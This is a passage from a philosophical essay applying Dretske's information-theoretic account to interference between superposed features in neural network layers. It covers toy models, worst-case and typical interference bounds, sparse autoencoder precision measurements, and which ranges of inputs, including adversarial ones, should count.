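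Thresholds in the retina involve a similar trade-off. One of Dretske's examples is a photoreceptor whose discharge carries the information that a photon has arrived. However, rods, the photoreceptors for dim light, sometimes respond when no photon has arrived. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* (Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila, 2017) describes how later stages reduce this noise. In mice, a threshold at the rods' first synapse removes much of the noise but also loses about half of the responses to single photons. In primates, the On pathway, one of the retina's two output pathways, has a further threshold that lets signals through only when at least two responses coincide. In a model of this pathway, that threshold cuts false positives more than 30-fold, but a flash has to be about 40% stronger to be detected three times out of four.

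Spontaneous responses in the rods can coincide too, so this threshold reduces false alarms without ruling them out. In the pentagon, interference can't exceed 0.618, so no combination of other features can cause a firing once the threshold is above that value. This depends on having only four other features, each with a value of at most 1. In a layer with thousands of features, the maximum interference may be far above any readout the feature itself could produce.

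### The exact readout as the signal

So far the signal has been a firing. The exact value of the readout is a different signal, and in the pentagon it tells far more. To see why, write the two overlaps exactly, as $(\sqrt5 - 1)/4$ and $-(\sqrt5 + 1)/4$. The readout of feature 1 then becomes

$$f_1 - \frac{a+b}{4} + \frac{\sqrt5\,(a-b)}{4}.$$

Because $\sqrt5$ is irrational, two inputs have the same readout only if they agree on both $a - b$ and $f_1 - (a+b)/4$. If two such inputs differ in feature 1, $a + b$ must be 4 larger in the input where feature 1 is on, so the other four features must all be on in that input and all off in the other. The exact readout therefore determines whether feature 1 is on except when all five features are on or all five are off, since both of those inputs give a readout of 0.

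Any exact readout other than 0 determines whether feature 1 is on. For example, the feature is off at 0.309 and on at 0.5, whatever the input distribution. A nonzero readout also determines how many neighbours and how many far features are on, though not which ones. At a readout of 0, the probability that feature 1 is on is $p^5/(p^5+q^5)$, which is about one in ten billion at $p = 0.01$ but one half at $p = 0.5$.

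The same pentagon, with the same input, can thus fail or satisfy Dretske's condition depending on what counts as the signal. Suppose that $p = 0.01$ and only feature 1 is on, so its readout is 1. Given only that the readout is above 0, the probability that feature 1 is on is 34%, but given that the readout is exactly 1, it is certain. Dretske allows for this in an example where a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The pattern carries the information that the friend has arrived, but a knock alone doesn't. Someone who hears the pattern but would have believed it was her friend after any knock doesn't know that he is there, because her belief didn't depend on the pattern.

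A ReLU is a little like this careless listener. In increasing order, the readouts 0.191, 0.309, 0.5, 0.618 and 0.809 mean that feature 1 is on, off, on, off and on. No single threshold can sort them correctly, so a later layer would need several neurons to use the information that the exact value carries. (Whether unused information of this kind bears on what a readout indicates is a question about content, which arithmetic can't answer.)

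In a network this small, even a 16-bit format is precise enough to separate readouts that lead to different conclusions about feature 1. The closest such readouts are 0.118 apart, far more than the format's rounding errors near 1. But the number of possible readouts grows quickly with the number of features, and a format with limited precision can represent only so many distinct values in a given range.

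The complete activation vector contains more information than any single readout. Of the pentagon's 32 possible inputs, only the one with all features on and the one with all features off produce the same vector. In every other case, the vector determines all five features.

### Graded feature values

In Elhage and colleagues' networks, a feature that was present could have any value between 0 and 1, which brings back much of the ambiguity that exact readouts had removed.

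The opposite pair and the triangle are affected least. A readout above 0 still guarantees that the feature is present, because interference can't raise the readout. But the readout no longer determines the feature's value. In the pair, $h = 0.3$ can come from values of 0.3 and 0, or from 0.9 and 0.6, though it does guarantee that feature 1 has a value of at least 0.3.

In the pentagon, the exact readout may not even show whether feature 1 is present. A readout of 0.2 can come from feature 1 alone at 0.2, or from a single neighbour at about 0.65. Readouts above 0.618 still guarantee that feature 1 is present, but a threshold that high now misses it much more often, because a weakly present feature can't reach it alone. If feature 1 is present alone and all its values are equally likely, a threshold of 0.7 misses it 70% of the time. When features were only on or off, the same threshold never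 missed a feature that was on alone.

Even the complete activation vector can be ambiguous. Suppose the two neighbours of feature 1 have values of 0.9 and 0.5, and all other features are absent. The same vector results if feature 1 has a value of about 0.31 and the stronger neighbour has 0.4, or if feature 1 has a value of about 0.96 and one far feature has about 0.65. If features are rarely present and their values are uniformly distributed, the probability that feature 1 is present, given this vector, is about 0.62. Elhage and colleagues note that several features present at once can allow more than one reconstruction of the same vector.

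Whether a network encodes a property as graded may depend on how hard the property is to detect. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts being in French with fixed phrases such as "social security". A neuron can detect the phrase from two words, which should leave a wide gap between its lowest activation when the phrase is present and its highest when it is absent. Later layers can then use the feature with few false positives. A network may have to combine many small pieces of evidence to detect French. Even if a text is either in French or not, the network may encode something closer to the probability that it is, with no sharp boundary between the two cases.

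Training doesn't necessarily remove false alarms either, because it minimises average error. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) analyse toy networks with two dimensions, for inputs in which exactly one feature is present and has a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They prove that several regular polygons of feature directions, including the pentagon, are critical points, where very small changes to the weights and biases leave the error almost unchanged. Training can therefore settle there. The bias is 0 for the square, where no overlap is positive, and about −0.28 for the pentagon, whose feature directions have a length of about 1.17.

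In a pentagon with directions of length 1, this would correspond to a threshold of about 0.21. Either neighbour can still cause a false alarm if its value is above 0.67. For the inputs that Chen and colleagues consider, when feature 1's output is above 0, the probability that the feature is present is only about 0.54. These false alarms add little to the average error because their outputs never exceed 0.14, and a more negative bias would lower the outputs of features that are present. The activation vector, however, fully determines each of these inputs. Only one feature is present at a time, so the vector's direction identifies the feature and its length gives the value.

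## Wide layers: guarantees, probabilities and measurements

A layer in a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and may encode many times as many features, so nobody can list its possible inputs as one can for the pentagon. Theorists instead bound the worst-case interference or estimate its typical size. These approaches can give very different answers for the same layer.

### What small overlaps guarantee

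Suppose that a layer of $m$ dimensions encodes $n$ features along directions of length 1, and that the overlap between any two directions is between $-\mu$ and $\mu$. Suppose also that at most $k$ features are active on any input, with values between −1 and 1. Each active feature then shifts the readout of an absent feature by at most $\mu$, so the total interference is at most $k\mu$. If the feature being read is active, only $k-1$ others can interfere, so the limit is $(k-1)\mu$.

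For features that are either on or off, an absent feature's readout is therefore at most $k\mu$, and a present feature's readout is at least $1-(k-1)\mu$. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two without error if

$$k\mu < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

By Dretske's definition, a firing then carries the information that the feature is on, and the absence of a firing carries the information that it is off. This is true for every input distribution that respects the limit of $k$ active features. Whether one may assume such a limit depends on which inputs count.

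The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it ignores the signs of the overlaps. In the pentagon, the largest overlap in magnitude is −0.809, so the condition fails even for a single active feature. Yet a threshold of 0.7 ruled out false alarms there, because the large overlaps were all negative.

Graded values make the condition stricter. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a threshold has to fit between the largest interference on absent features and the lowest readout of any present one. If a feature can be present with a value as low as 0.05, $k\mu$ has to be below about 0.025.

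How small can $\mu$ be? The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, gives a lower limit for any arrangement of $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, this comes to about 0.041. By this argument, even a perfect arrangement could guarantee error-free readouts for at most 12 active features. When there are at least twice as many features as dimensions, $\mu$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2m}$. The condition $k\mu<\tfrac12$ then requires $m$ to be more than $2k^2$, so doubling the number of active features quadruples the width needed for the guarantee.

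### One linear map or a search

That quadratic requirement might be a weakness of the argument, since a better way of reading features might need fewer dimensions. One option is to read a feature along a direction other than its own. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. If one reads "cat" along a direction perpendicular to the "happy" direction, and "happy" along one perpendicular to the "cat" direction, neither reading contains any interference. A later layer can do this because its weights need not match the directions along which the earlier layer wrote the features.

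With many more features than dimensions, this freedom doesn't remove the quadratic cost. Garg and colleagues prove that a single linear map that reads every combination of up to $k$ active features correctly needs a width of at least about

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k},$$

up to a constant factor, and that a width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough. The second result is good news for superposition. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

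Their proof of the lower limit starts from a table of how strongly each feature contributes to each reading, scaled so that every feature contributes 1 to its own. A layer of $m$ dimensions can only produce a table of rank $m$ or less, and by a known theorem, the off-diagonal entries of such a table can't all be small if its rank is low. If the layer is too narrow, every sizeable group of features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature shifts the other's reading by more than $1/k$. Such pairs are then so common that at least $2k$ features shift some single reading this much, and at least $k$ of them must shift it in the same direction. When exactly those $k$ features are on, the reading shifts by more than 1, the amount its own feature would contribute.

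If no threshold on the linear map's readings separates two groups of inputs, adding a bias and a ReLU won't separate them either, because neither operation reorders the readings.

A sparse-optimization decoder can do much better. Given an activation vector, it finds the feature values that would produce that vector and have the smallest sum of absolute values. For suitable feature directions, which include most random ones, this recovers every combination of $k$ active features exactly with a width of order $k\log(n/k)$. With 4,096 features, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 50 for eight active features and about 155 for 32. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but a layer of 512 dimensions is more than wide enough in both cases.

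Such a decoder solves a new optimization problem for each input, which a network need not do. One layer of a network computes weighted sums followed by simple functions such as ReLUs, so the limits that Garg and colleagues prove apply to it. Several layers in a row could come closer to this kind of optimization. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can implement such iterative decoding, but adds that nobody knows how much language models use it. The difference in width is thus a difference between what can be worked out from the activation vector and what one readout shows. If the network never uses more than the readout, the better decoder helps only an outside observer.

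### 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions

Suppose someone draws 4,096 directions at random in a 512-dimensional space and fixes them. The largest overlap among the 8.4 million pairs will be about 0.23, so the condition $k\mu<\tfrac12$ covers two active features, or only one if the draw is unlucky. Errors can in fact occur with only four active features. For a typical feature, the four largest overlaps with other directions add up to about 0.59, so if exactly those four features are on, the readout exceeds 0.5 although the feature is absent.

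Hardly any inputs are that unfavourable. The squared overlaps of a direction with 512 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared overlap between two random directions is 1/512 on average. If $k$ features are on and their overlaps with the feature being read are unrelated to one another, the variances add up, and the interference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{k/512}.$$

This is 0.125 for eight active features and 0.25 for 32. Positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, so the interference grows with the square root of $k$ rather than with $k$.

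The interference is approximately normally distributed. Vompa tested this approximation with simulations of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, with two to 24 features active and 40,000 trials per setting. The frequency of errors matched the approximation more closely as errors became rarer.

Now let each input have exactly $k$ features on, with every combination equally likely, and let a readout fire above 0.5. With eight features on, an absent feature's readout fires only if interference exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100,000. With 32 on, the threshold is only two standard deviations, which interference exceeds about 2.3% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of absent features gives the average number of false alarms per input.

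| Features on ($k$) | Correct firings per input | False alarms per input | P(feature given firing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.99999 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 31.3 | 92 | 0.25 |

The figures are averages over the 4,096 features, and individual features vary somewhat. A typical feature fails Dretske's condition in every row, even the first, where fewer than one firing in 100,000 is a false alarm.

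Raising the threshold can restore certainty, as in the pentagon, but many more of the feature's occurrences now go undetected. With eight features on, the worst possible interference on a typical absent feature is about 1.11. A firing above that value guarantees that the feature is on, but only about one in six inputs with the feature would produce one. With 32 features on, the worst case is about 3.9, nearly four times the feature's own contribution, and a present feature would practically never reach it. A modest increase in the threshold is much more useful when certainty isn't required. With 32 features on, a threshold of 1 raises the probability of the feature given a firing from 0.25 to 0.99, although half of the feature's occurrences then go undetected.

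A language model may make this trade without anyone choosing it. Many models rescale each activation vector to a fixed length before passing it to the next layer. Vompa notes that this leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged, because both scale by the same factor. But rescaling does change how a fixed threshold compares with a feature's contribution to its readout. If the fixed length is $\sqrt{512}$, a feature that is on contributes about 8 when eight features are on and about 4 when 32 are on. A threshold of 4 is half of the feature's contribution in the first case and all of it in the second. On crowded inputs, a layer with this threshold would miss half of the features but produce few false alarms.

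The theorems also require far more dimensions for the worst case than for the typical case. Suppose that all 4,096 readouts should be right at a threshold of 0.5 with a probability of at least 99%. For eight active features, Vompa's bound requires about 870 dimensions. The construction that Garg and colleagues use requires about 10,900 for random directions to work for *every* combination of eight features with the same probability. For 32 active features, the figures are about 3,500 and 174,000.

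Vompa's 99% is a probability over random directions and inputs together, not over the inputs to one fixed network. But his bound holds for every combination of active features, so a randomly drawn layer gets at least 99% of inputs completely right on average, though a particular layer may do better or worse.

There is also no reason to expect training to leave directions random. It can push apart the directions of features that often occur together, or align them so that the interference helps. The random layer is best used as a baseline, and its probabilities hold only if features are on independently of one another, apart from the fixed total.

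### The effect of a feature's rarity

As in the pentagon, the rarer a feature is, the less likely it is to be on given a firing. With 32 features on, a firing multiplies the odds that the feature is on by about 43. But each feature is on for only one input in 128, so the odds after a firing are about 1 to 3.

Real features vary widely in how common they are. Suppose one feature is more or less common than the others, but the overlaps and the number of features that are on stay the same. The probability that this feature is on, given a firing above 0.5, is then roughly as follows.

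| How often the feature is on | $k=8$ | $k=16$ | $k=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all inputs | 0.99997 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 1 input in 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

With 32 features on, a firing is correct 98% of the time for a feature present in half of all inputs, but only about once in 2,300 firings for a feature present in one input in 100,000. The interference has the same spread in both readouts, and both thresholds are the same distance from it. A low probability of a feature given a firing is therefore not enough to show that there is much interference.

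A guarantee that rests on $k\mu<\tfrac12$ holds however rare a feature is, because it rules out false alarms. But if false alarms are only improbable, most firings of a rare enough feature will be false alarms.

### Measured precision in language models

In a real language model, nobody knows the full list of features or their directions, so researchers estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder. They train this small network on the model's activation vectors and give it far more units than the vectors have dimensions. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The autoencoder then approximates the vector by adding up one direction per unit, each scaled by the unit's activation. Training penalises large activations as well as reconstruction errors, so that only a few units are active at a time. Researchers usually call the units "features"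 too, but a unit is a detector, and it is an open question which property of the input, if any, it detects. A unit's precision is the probability that the supposed property is present when the unit fires.

Researchers at Anthropic published some of the first careful measurements in 2023, for a single-layer language model. They looked for units that seemed to indicate something a computer could check, such as Arabic script, which has its own range of characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which one unit was active. Arabic's share was 25% where the unit was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

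These figures are stronger than they look, because Arabic is rare. When this unit fires, the odds that the token is in Arabic script rise by a factor of about 3,300, so the unit must have fired on fewer than one in 3,000 tokens in other scripts. For an activation above 5, the factor is nearly 38,000. If half of the tokens had been Arabic and the unit had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, its precision would have been above 99.9% instead of 81%.

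*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes another case in which weak firings are less reliable than strong ones. One unit responds mostly to apostrophes. Nearly all the tokens that activate it strongly are apostrophes, but those that activate it weakly also include other punctuation.

In a larger study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million units on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Abstract properties can't be checked against a list of characters, so the researchers had another language model score about 1,000 firings of each of four units, which they had chosen because the units seemed easy to interpret. The scores ranged from 0, if the proposed property was irrelevant to the text, to 3, if it clearly matched the words on which the unit fired.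 Strong firings almost always matched the proposed property, and the scores fell as activations weakened. For example, the strongest firings of a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge are nearly all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* fairly objects to naming the unit after its strongest activations, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the unit is active. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations influence the model's behavior most, and that setting weak activations to zero makes units more specific without adding much reconstruction error. But this amounts to choosing a higher threshold. Activation above that threshold then indicates the bridge, and that is a different event from the unit merely being active.

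Measurements of this kind can't show that a unit meets Dretske's condition, which requires a probability of 1, however good the unit is. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 strong firings and finds no false alarms. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows only that fewer than about 0.3% of such firings are false. A sample can refute the hypothesis that the probability is 1, but it can't distinguish 1 from 0.9999. Only an argument about the network's weights and its possible inputs could do that, and the condition $k\mu<\tfrac12$ provides one for layers simple enough to meet it.

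Researchers who already have a property in mind can instead train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from activation vectors. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* trained probes on only a few neurons at a time, for over 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The probes' measured precision depends heavily on the choice of negative examples, which are examples without the property. If the negative examples for a politician probe are random words, hardly any of them refer to people, so a probe that merely detects people looks precise. The same probe does badly if the negative examples are people of other professions.

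The proportion of positive examples matters just as much. A probe might fire for 95% of texts with a property and 5% of texts without it. Its precision would be 95% on a test set where half the texts have the property, but only about 2% on ordinary text where one in 1,000 has it.

### How much of the shortfall is interference

In the layer of random directions, interference alone makes precision rise steeply with the readout. With eight features on, a readout of 0.5 comes from a present feature in less than 0.1% of cases, a readout of 0.6 in 38%, and a readout of 0.7 in 99.8%. Interference would therefore produce the pattern that the autoencoder studies found, but so would other causes. Templeton and colleagues list several for the weak firings of their units. The model might use the strength of an activation to encode how confident it is, or how central an example is. The autoencoder might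 have separated the features badly, or the researchers might have described the property slightly wrongly. They also list interference between directions that aren't quite perpendicular, but they don't estimate how much of the weak firing it explains.

Some of the shortfall in the 2023 measurements certainly came from the labels. In the same one-layer model, one unit responds to DNA sequences (long strings of A, C, G and T). The automatic test for DNA missed sequences that contained spaces or punctuation, so it counted some correct firings as false alarms. A better test would have raised the precision without any change to the network or the autoencoder.

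However, the label can't explain everything. The researchers trained a second one-layer model on the same data from a different random start and found a very similar unit for Arabic script, whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the first unit's. They applied the same test for Arabic to both units, but the second was more specific at low activations, so the difference must come from the networks or the autoencoders. It could come from interference, since the second network would have arranged its directions differently, or from chance differences in how well the two autoencoders had learned.

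The content of a false alarm is not enough to identify interference. If the overlaps were random, interference would come from features unrelated to the unit's label, so the Golden Gate Bridge unit would sometimes fire weakly on tax law. Weak firings on other landmarks would then suggest that the label is too narrow. But Templeton and colleagues also found that units whose directions lie close together tend to have related meanings. The direction for another San Francisco landmark may well overlap with the bridge's, and interference would then make the bridge unit fire weakly on text about that landmark. A related false alarm could therefore come from either interference or a label that is too narrow. An unrelated one is evidence against a merely narrow label, but it could still come from a badly trained autoencoder.

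The distinction between interference and a poor dictionary (the autoencoder's set of directions) is not entirely clear-cut, because a unit can be imprecise even if the autoencoder has found every direction correctly. Each unit takes one weighted sum of the activation vector, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, so it is subject to the limits that Garg and colleagues prove for a single linear map.

Vompa compared standard autoencoders, which read the vector in one step, with others that correct their first estimate in several further steps by subtracting what they have already explained and reading the remainder. On artificial data with 1,024 known features in 128 dimensions, where no labels can be wrong, the further steps improved the detection of active features. He then replaced activations in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, with each autoencoder's reconstruction.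 The one-step autoencoder raised the model's prediction error by 0.100 from a baseline of 1.98, while one that picks out features one after another over 32 steps raised it by 0.041.

A different method of reading and training therefore avoided more than half of the damage in that comparison, with the same language model and the same number of directions. This doesn't show that interference caused all of the avoidable damage, because each autoencoder learned its own dictionary along with its way of reading, and another multi-step method did slightly worse than the one-step autoencoder when Vompa gave it 16 steps. Prediction error also doesn't measure precision, since a reconstruction can preserve the model's output while its units fire on the wrong texts.

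High scores don't prove that a dictionary is good either. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions hardly move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They add that an autoencoder can do well while splitting one feature among several units. Such splitting affected the Arabic unit, which failed to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), while another unit specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. This lowers the share of Arabic tokens that the first unit detects but doesn't change its precision.

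Firings on other scripts make up 19% of all the Arabic unit's firings and 2% of its strong ones, so interference accounts for at most those shares. Errors in the test for Arabic may lower these limits further. A sharper estimate would need an experiment, such as decoding the same activation vectors by sparse optimization with the dictionary fixed and counting how many false firings disappear. Those that disappear would be due to interference in the one-step reading. Those that remain would more likely be due to the dictionary or the label, or the network might really be encoding the property on texts that don't have it.

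## Which inputs the conditional probability ranges over

The weights of a trained network determine which texts make its French readout fire, and the French language determines, at least roughly, which texts are in French. Neither determines how probable any text is. Somebody has to assign each text $x$ a probability $p(x)$, and then

$$P(\text{French} \mid \text{firing}) = \frac{\sum_{x \text{ fires and is French}} p(x)}{\sum_{x \text{ fires}} p(x)}.$$

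Dretske's condition requires a conditional probability of 1, and any false alarm with a positive probability brings it below 1. The condition therefore depends only on which texts have a probability above 0. Weaker standards also depend on how probable each text is. For the pentagon, the conditional probability rose from 0.34 to 0.80 because the features became more common.

### Training data, inputs in use and every possible input

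Suppose an English auction catalogue of clocks, carpets and wine activates so many features at once that interference alone makes the French readout fire. Whether the readout's firing carries the information that a text is in French then depends on whether the range of inputs includes this catalogue.

If the range is the training data and they happen to contain no such catalogue, every firing in the range is on a French text. But that may be a coincidence, and Dretske requires a lawful dependence. Finite lists of texts are full of coincidences. For example, if an exact value of the readout occurs on only one text, everything true of that text has a relative frequency of 1 given that value. Taking the range to be whatever the process behind the training data might have produced avoids these coincidences, but that process could easily have produced such an auction catalogue, so not every firing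 in the range would be on a French text.

The inputs a network receives in use may be a narrower range. A company might use the network to sort its customers' letters, none of which resembles a catalogue, so a firing carries the information that the letter is in French. If an auction house then becomes a customer and sends in its catalogue, a firing no longer carries that information, even though the weights haven't changed. What a fuel gauge indicates also depends on more than the gauge. But any given letter belongs to many ranges, such as the letters from its sender, the texts the company receives that month, and all the texts people have ever typed. The same firing can pass Dretske's test relative to the ranges that leave out the catalogue and fail it relative to those that include it.

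Counting every possible input avoids this choice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible texts, nearly all of them jumbles that nobody would type. If each has some positive probability, a single false alarm among them stops the firing from carrying the information. The pentagon with a threshold of 0.7 passes even this test. A wide layer is much less likely to pass, though the worst cases worked out for such layers may exaggerate the risk of false alarms. They allow every combination of features, and many combinations, such as "entirely in French" with "entirely in Finnish", correspond to no text.

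### The doorbell

Dretske rejects the widest range for ordinary instruments. He argues that if every possible fault or prankster counted, everything would be noise and no signal would communicate anything. By a similarly strict standard, no refrigerator is ever empty, since it always contains some dust or at least some molecules. So he assigns probability 0 to the failure of a channel condition. Epistemologists call such possible failures irrelevant alternatives.

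Dretske illustrates this with a doorbell, whose ring carries the information that someone is pressing the button. In a passage that *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes, he supposes that the wires short-circuit, so that the bell sometimes rings with nobody at the door. The ring then carries no information about the button. But while the wires work properly, the mere possibility of a short circuit doesn't stop the ring from carrying that information. According to Scarantino, Dretske also treats the absence of a demon who presses the button as a channel condition.

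Scarantino accepts this for the sake of argument and points to children who ring the bell and run away. Such pranks do happen, and the wiring works properly when they do, so the probability that a visitor is at the door, given the ring, is below 1. The ring still carries the information that somebody pressed the button.

A network's weights correspond to the wires. A memory fault that altered a weight would be like a short circuit, and it seems reasonable to ignore that possibility while the hardware works. The auction catalogue is more like the children, because the network processes it exactly as it processes any other text, and the other features reach the French readout through undamaged weights. The firing still carries the information that the text either is in French or has some other combination of features that pushes the readout above the threshold. To claim that it indicates simply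 that the text is in French, one has to exclude the catalogue because of facts about which texts occur, since nothing is wrong with the channel.

### A limit on the number of active features

When all overlaps are small enough, the guarantee for wide layers rules out false alarms on every text with at most $k$ active features. If "no more than $k$ features are active" were a channel condition, the guarantee would make the probability 1, and the catalogue would be an irrelevant alternative.

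Dretske describes channel conditions as "fixed, stable, enduring". The number of active features changes from one text to the next, so it doesn't fit this description. Only an upper limit on that number could be fixed, and the usual toy networks have no such limit because their sparsity is set as a probability for each feature. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, uses inputs with 100 features, each active independently with a set probability. If that probability is 10%, ten features are active on average, but more than 20 are active on about one input in 1,200, and all 100 are active with a probability of $10^{-100}$.

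For real texts, the limit on how many features are active at once has to come from facts about the texts, or about how the network processes them before they reach the layer, and not from the overlaps between feature directions. A perfect arrangement of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions could guarantee correct readouts for at most 12 active features, while the guarantee for a typical random arrangement covers only two. Suppose a researcher makes both guarantees apply by assuming that texts activate at most 12 features in a network with the first arrangement and at most two in a network with the second. If both networks process the same texts and encode the same features, at least one of these limits is wrong or needlessly strict, because the size of a network's overlaps doesn't change how many things a text mentions.

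Such facts sometimes exist. A single word can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday", so at most one of the seven features for the names of days can be active on it. An earlier stage of a network could also enforce a limit by passing on only the $k$ strongest features and setting the rest to zero. Some sparse autoencoders do this with their units. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* trained such autoencoders on an image classifier with $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32. There the limit applies only to the autoencoder's description of a layer, not to the features the layer encodes. But if a network had such a step before the layer, the limit would hold on every input and would count as a channel condition just as the wiring of a doorbell does.

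Without a step of this kind, a researcher can still count the active features in a large sample of texts. If the highest count is 40, higher counts are probably rare, but an unseen text may have 50. A count of 40 is already too high for the guarantee to apply, even with the perfect arrangement.

Dretske concedes that there is an "arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what may count as permanent enough to be a channel condition. He finds this harmless because our ordinary concept of knowledge contains the same element. That may be true, and people may agree well enough about which doubts a householder can ignore when the doorbell rings. But they have no such shared practice for the number of features active in a layer, so his defence helps little in choosing $k$.

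### Rare texts and excluded texts

Dretske's treatment of lotteries implies that we can't ignore a possibility just because it is very unlikely. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, a ticket holder can't know before the draw that she will lose, however confident she is, because her one-in-a-million chance of winning means she lacks the information that she will lose.

A gauge's spring may well be more likely to break than a given lottery ticket is to win, yet Dretske counts the win as a possibility and ignores the break, so improbability can't be what separates the two cases. A winning ticket is one of the results a lottery exists to produce, whereas a broken spring changes the connection between the tank and the needle. By this criterion the catalogue belongs with the winning ticket, because it is one of the things people write and the connection between text and readout is intact when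 the network processes it.

An engineer may have good reasons to ignore a false alarm that occurs on one text in a million. But if she calls the readout certain, she has in effect adopted a threshold below 1, and Dretske's problem with conjunctions returns. If a layer has 4,096 readouts with this false alarm rate, each would count as certain on its own, but up to 0.4% of texts could have a false alarm somewhere in the layer.

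### When the signal has to be impossible

Dretske also gave a second account of information, in terms of laws. In his 1981 book he explains that by a conditional probability of 1 he means a lawful regularity that rules out the signal when $s$ is not $F$. Scarantino points out that this condition, unlike the original, doesn't mention what the receiver knows and requires the perfect correlation to rest on a law. If laws hold at all times and places and don't mention particular individuals, very few signals meet this standard. A correlation that depends on the wiring of one house, for example, does not. Dretske later required only that some condition, "lawful or otherwise", explain why the correlation persists. Scarantino objects that even this version requires a perfect correlation.

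A deterministic network fits the law-based account better than a doorbell does. Given the weights, it is a matter of arithmetic which texts make the readout fire. If $A$ is the set of admissible texts and $\theta$ the threshold, the firing carries the information that a text is in French only if

$$\text{no } x \in A \text{ has } \text{readout}(x) > \theta \text{ without being in French.}$$

This removes the probabilities. When $A$ is finite and each text in it has a positive probability, the result is the same as before. The two accounts can differ when inputs vary continuously, because an event can then be possible and still have a probability of 0. Suppose a readout gives a false alarm only when some other feature has a value of exactly 0.5. If that feature's values are spread smoothly between 0 and 1, the probability of a false alarm is 0, which satisfies the original definition. It doesn't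 satisfy the law-based one, since the false alarm can happen. (A computer stores only finitely many different numbers, so the difference disappears in practice.)

The law-based account also requires finding out whether any catalogue is admissible, rather than how often catalogues occur, because a single admissible catalogue is as damaging as many.

The account doesn't specify the set $A$. Read strictly, it suggests that $A$ should contain every text the network can process, because the arithmetic is the same for all of them. Then even one false alarm on a meaningless jumble of words would defeat the claim about French. Dretske's relaxed version allows a smaller set, provided that something explains why false alarms don't occur. The company that sorts letters might have such an explanation if, for instance, it accepts only short letters on a printed form, but a record of past success alone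 would not be enough.

### Inputs built to exploit interference

People can also build inputs on which interference makes a network respond as if an absent feature were present. Natural text may never resemble these inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* describes interference as small on the data a network normally receives but potentially large in the worst case.

If the range is every possible input, it includes inputs built to mislead the network. If the range is the training data, it includes them only when engineers have added them, which some do to make networks harder to fool. Training on these inputs changes the network as well as the range. The same paper suggests thinking of ordinary training as reducing average interference, and of training on misleading inputs as reducing the worst interference. In its toy networks, ordinary training left about twice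 as much interference between features on average as training on misleading inputs did. Elimadi gave 30 of his 100 features large values and the other 70 small ones. Networks trained partly on misleading inputs stopped encoding exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. So training on a wider range of inputs can leave the network with no readout for a feature, in which case the question of what that readout indicates no longer arises.

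If the conditional probability ranges over the inputs a network receives in use, the relevance of inputs built to fool it depends on who supplies the inputs. Such inputs are practically irrelevant for a network that processes an archive of nineteenth-century letters, because the letters predate neural networks. They are relevant for a spam filter, because spammers have good reason to send them. A firing could therefore carry the information that a text is in French in the archive but not in the filter, even if the weights are identical.

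Which inputs count depends on the network's surroundings, not on what someone is worried about. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, reports that Dretske objects to theories on which people can lose their knowledge simply because someone mentions a sceptical possibility. By the same reasoning, proving that a misleading text exists doesn't change what the firings on the archive indicate, unless someone adds that text to the archive.

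Jäger himself thinks that Dretske's treatment of far-fetched possibilities has a serious problem. Dretske accepts that no signal can rule out every imaginable possibility, such as a deceptive demon, but his definition seems to let signals do so. If a text is in French, it isn't an English text that someone built to trigger the French readout. So if a firing makes it certain that the text is in French, it also makes it certain that nobody has played this trick. If the trick had some probability beforehand, the firing meets both parts of Dretske's definition and carries the information that there was no trick. It is hard to see how a readout could provide that information, since the trick would have produced the same firing. Jäger concludes that Dretske has to revise his definition substantially or accept scepticism. He adds that Dretske agreed with the argument in correspondence but was fairly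 optimistic about a repair.

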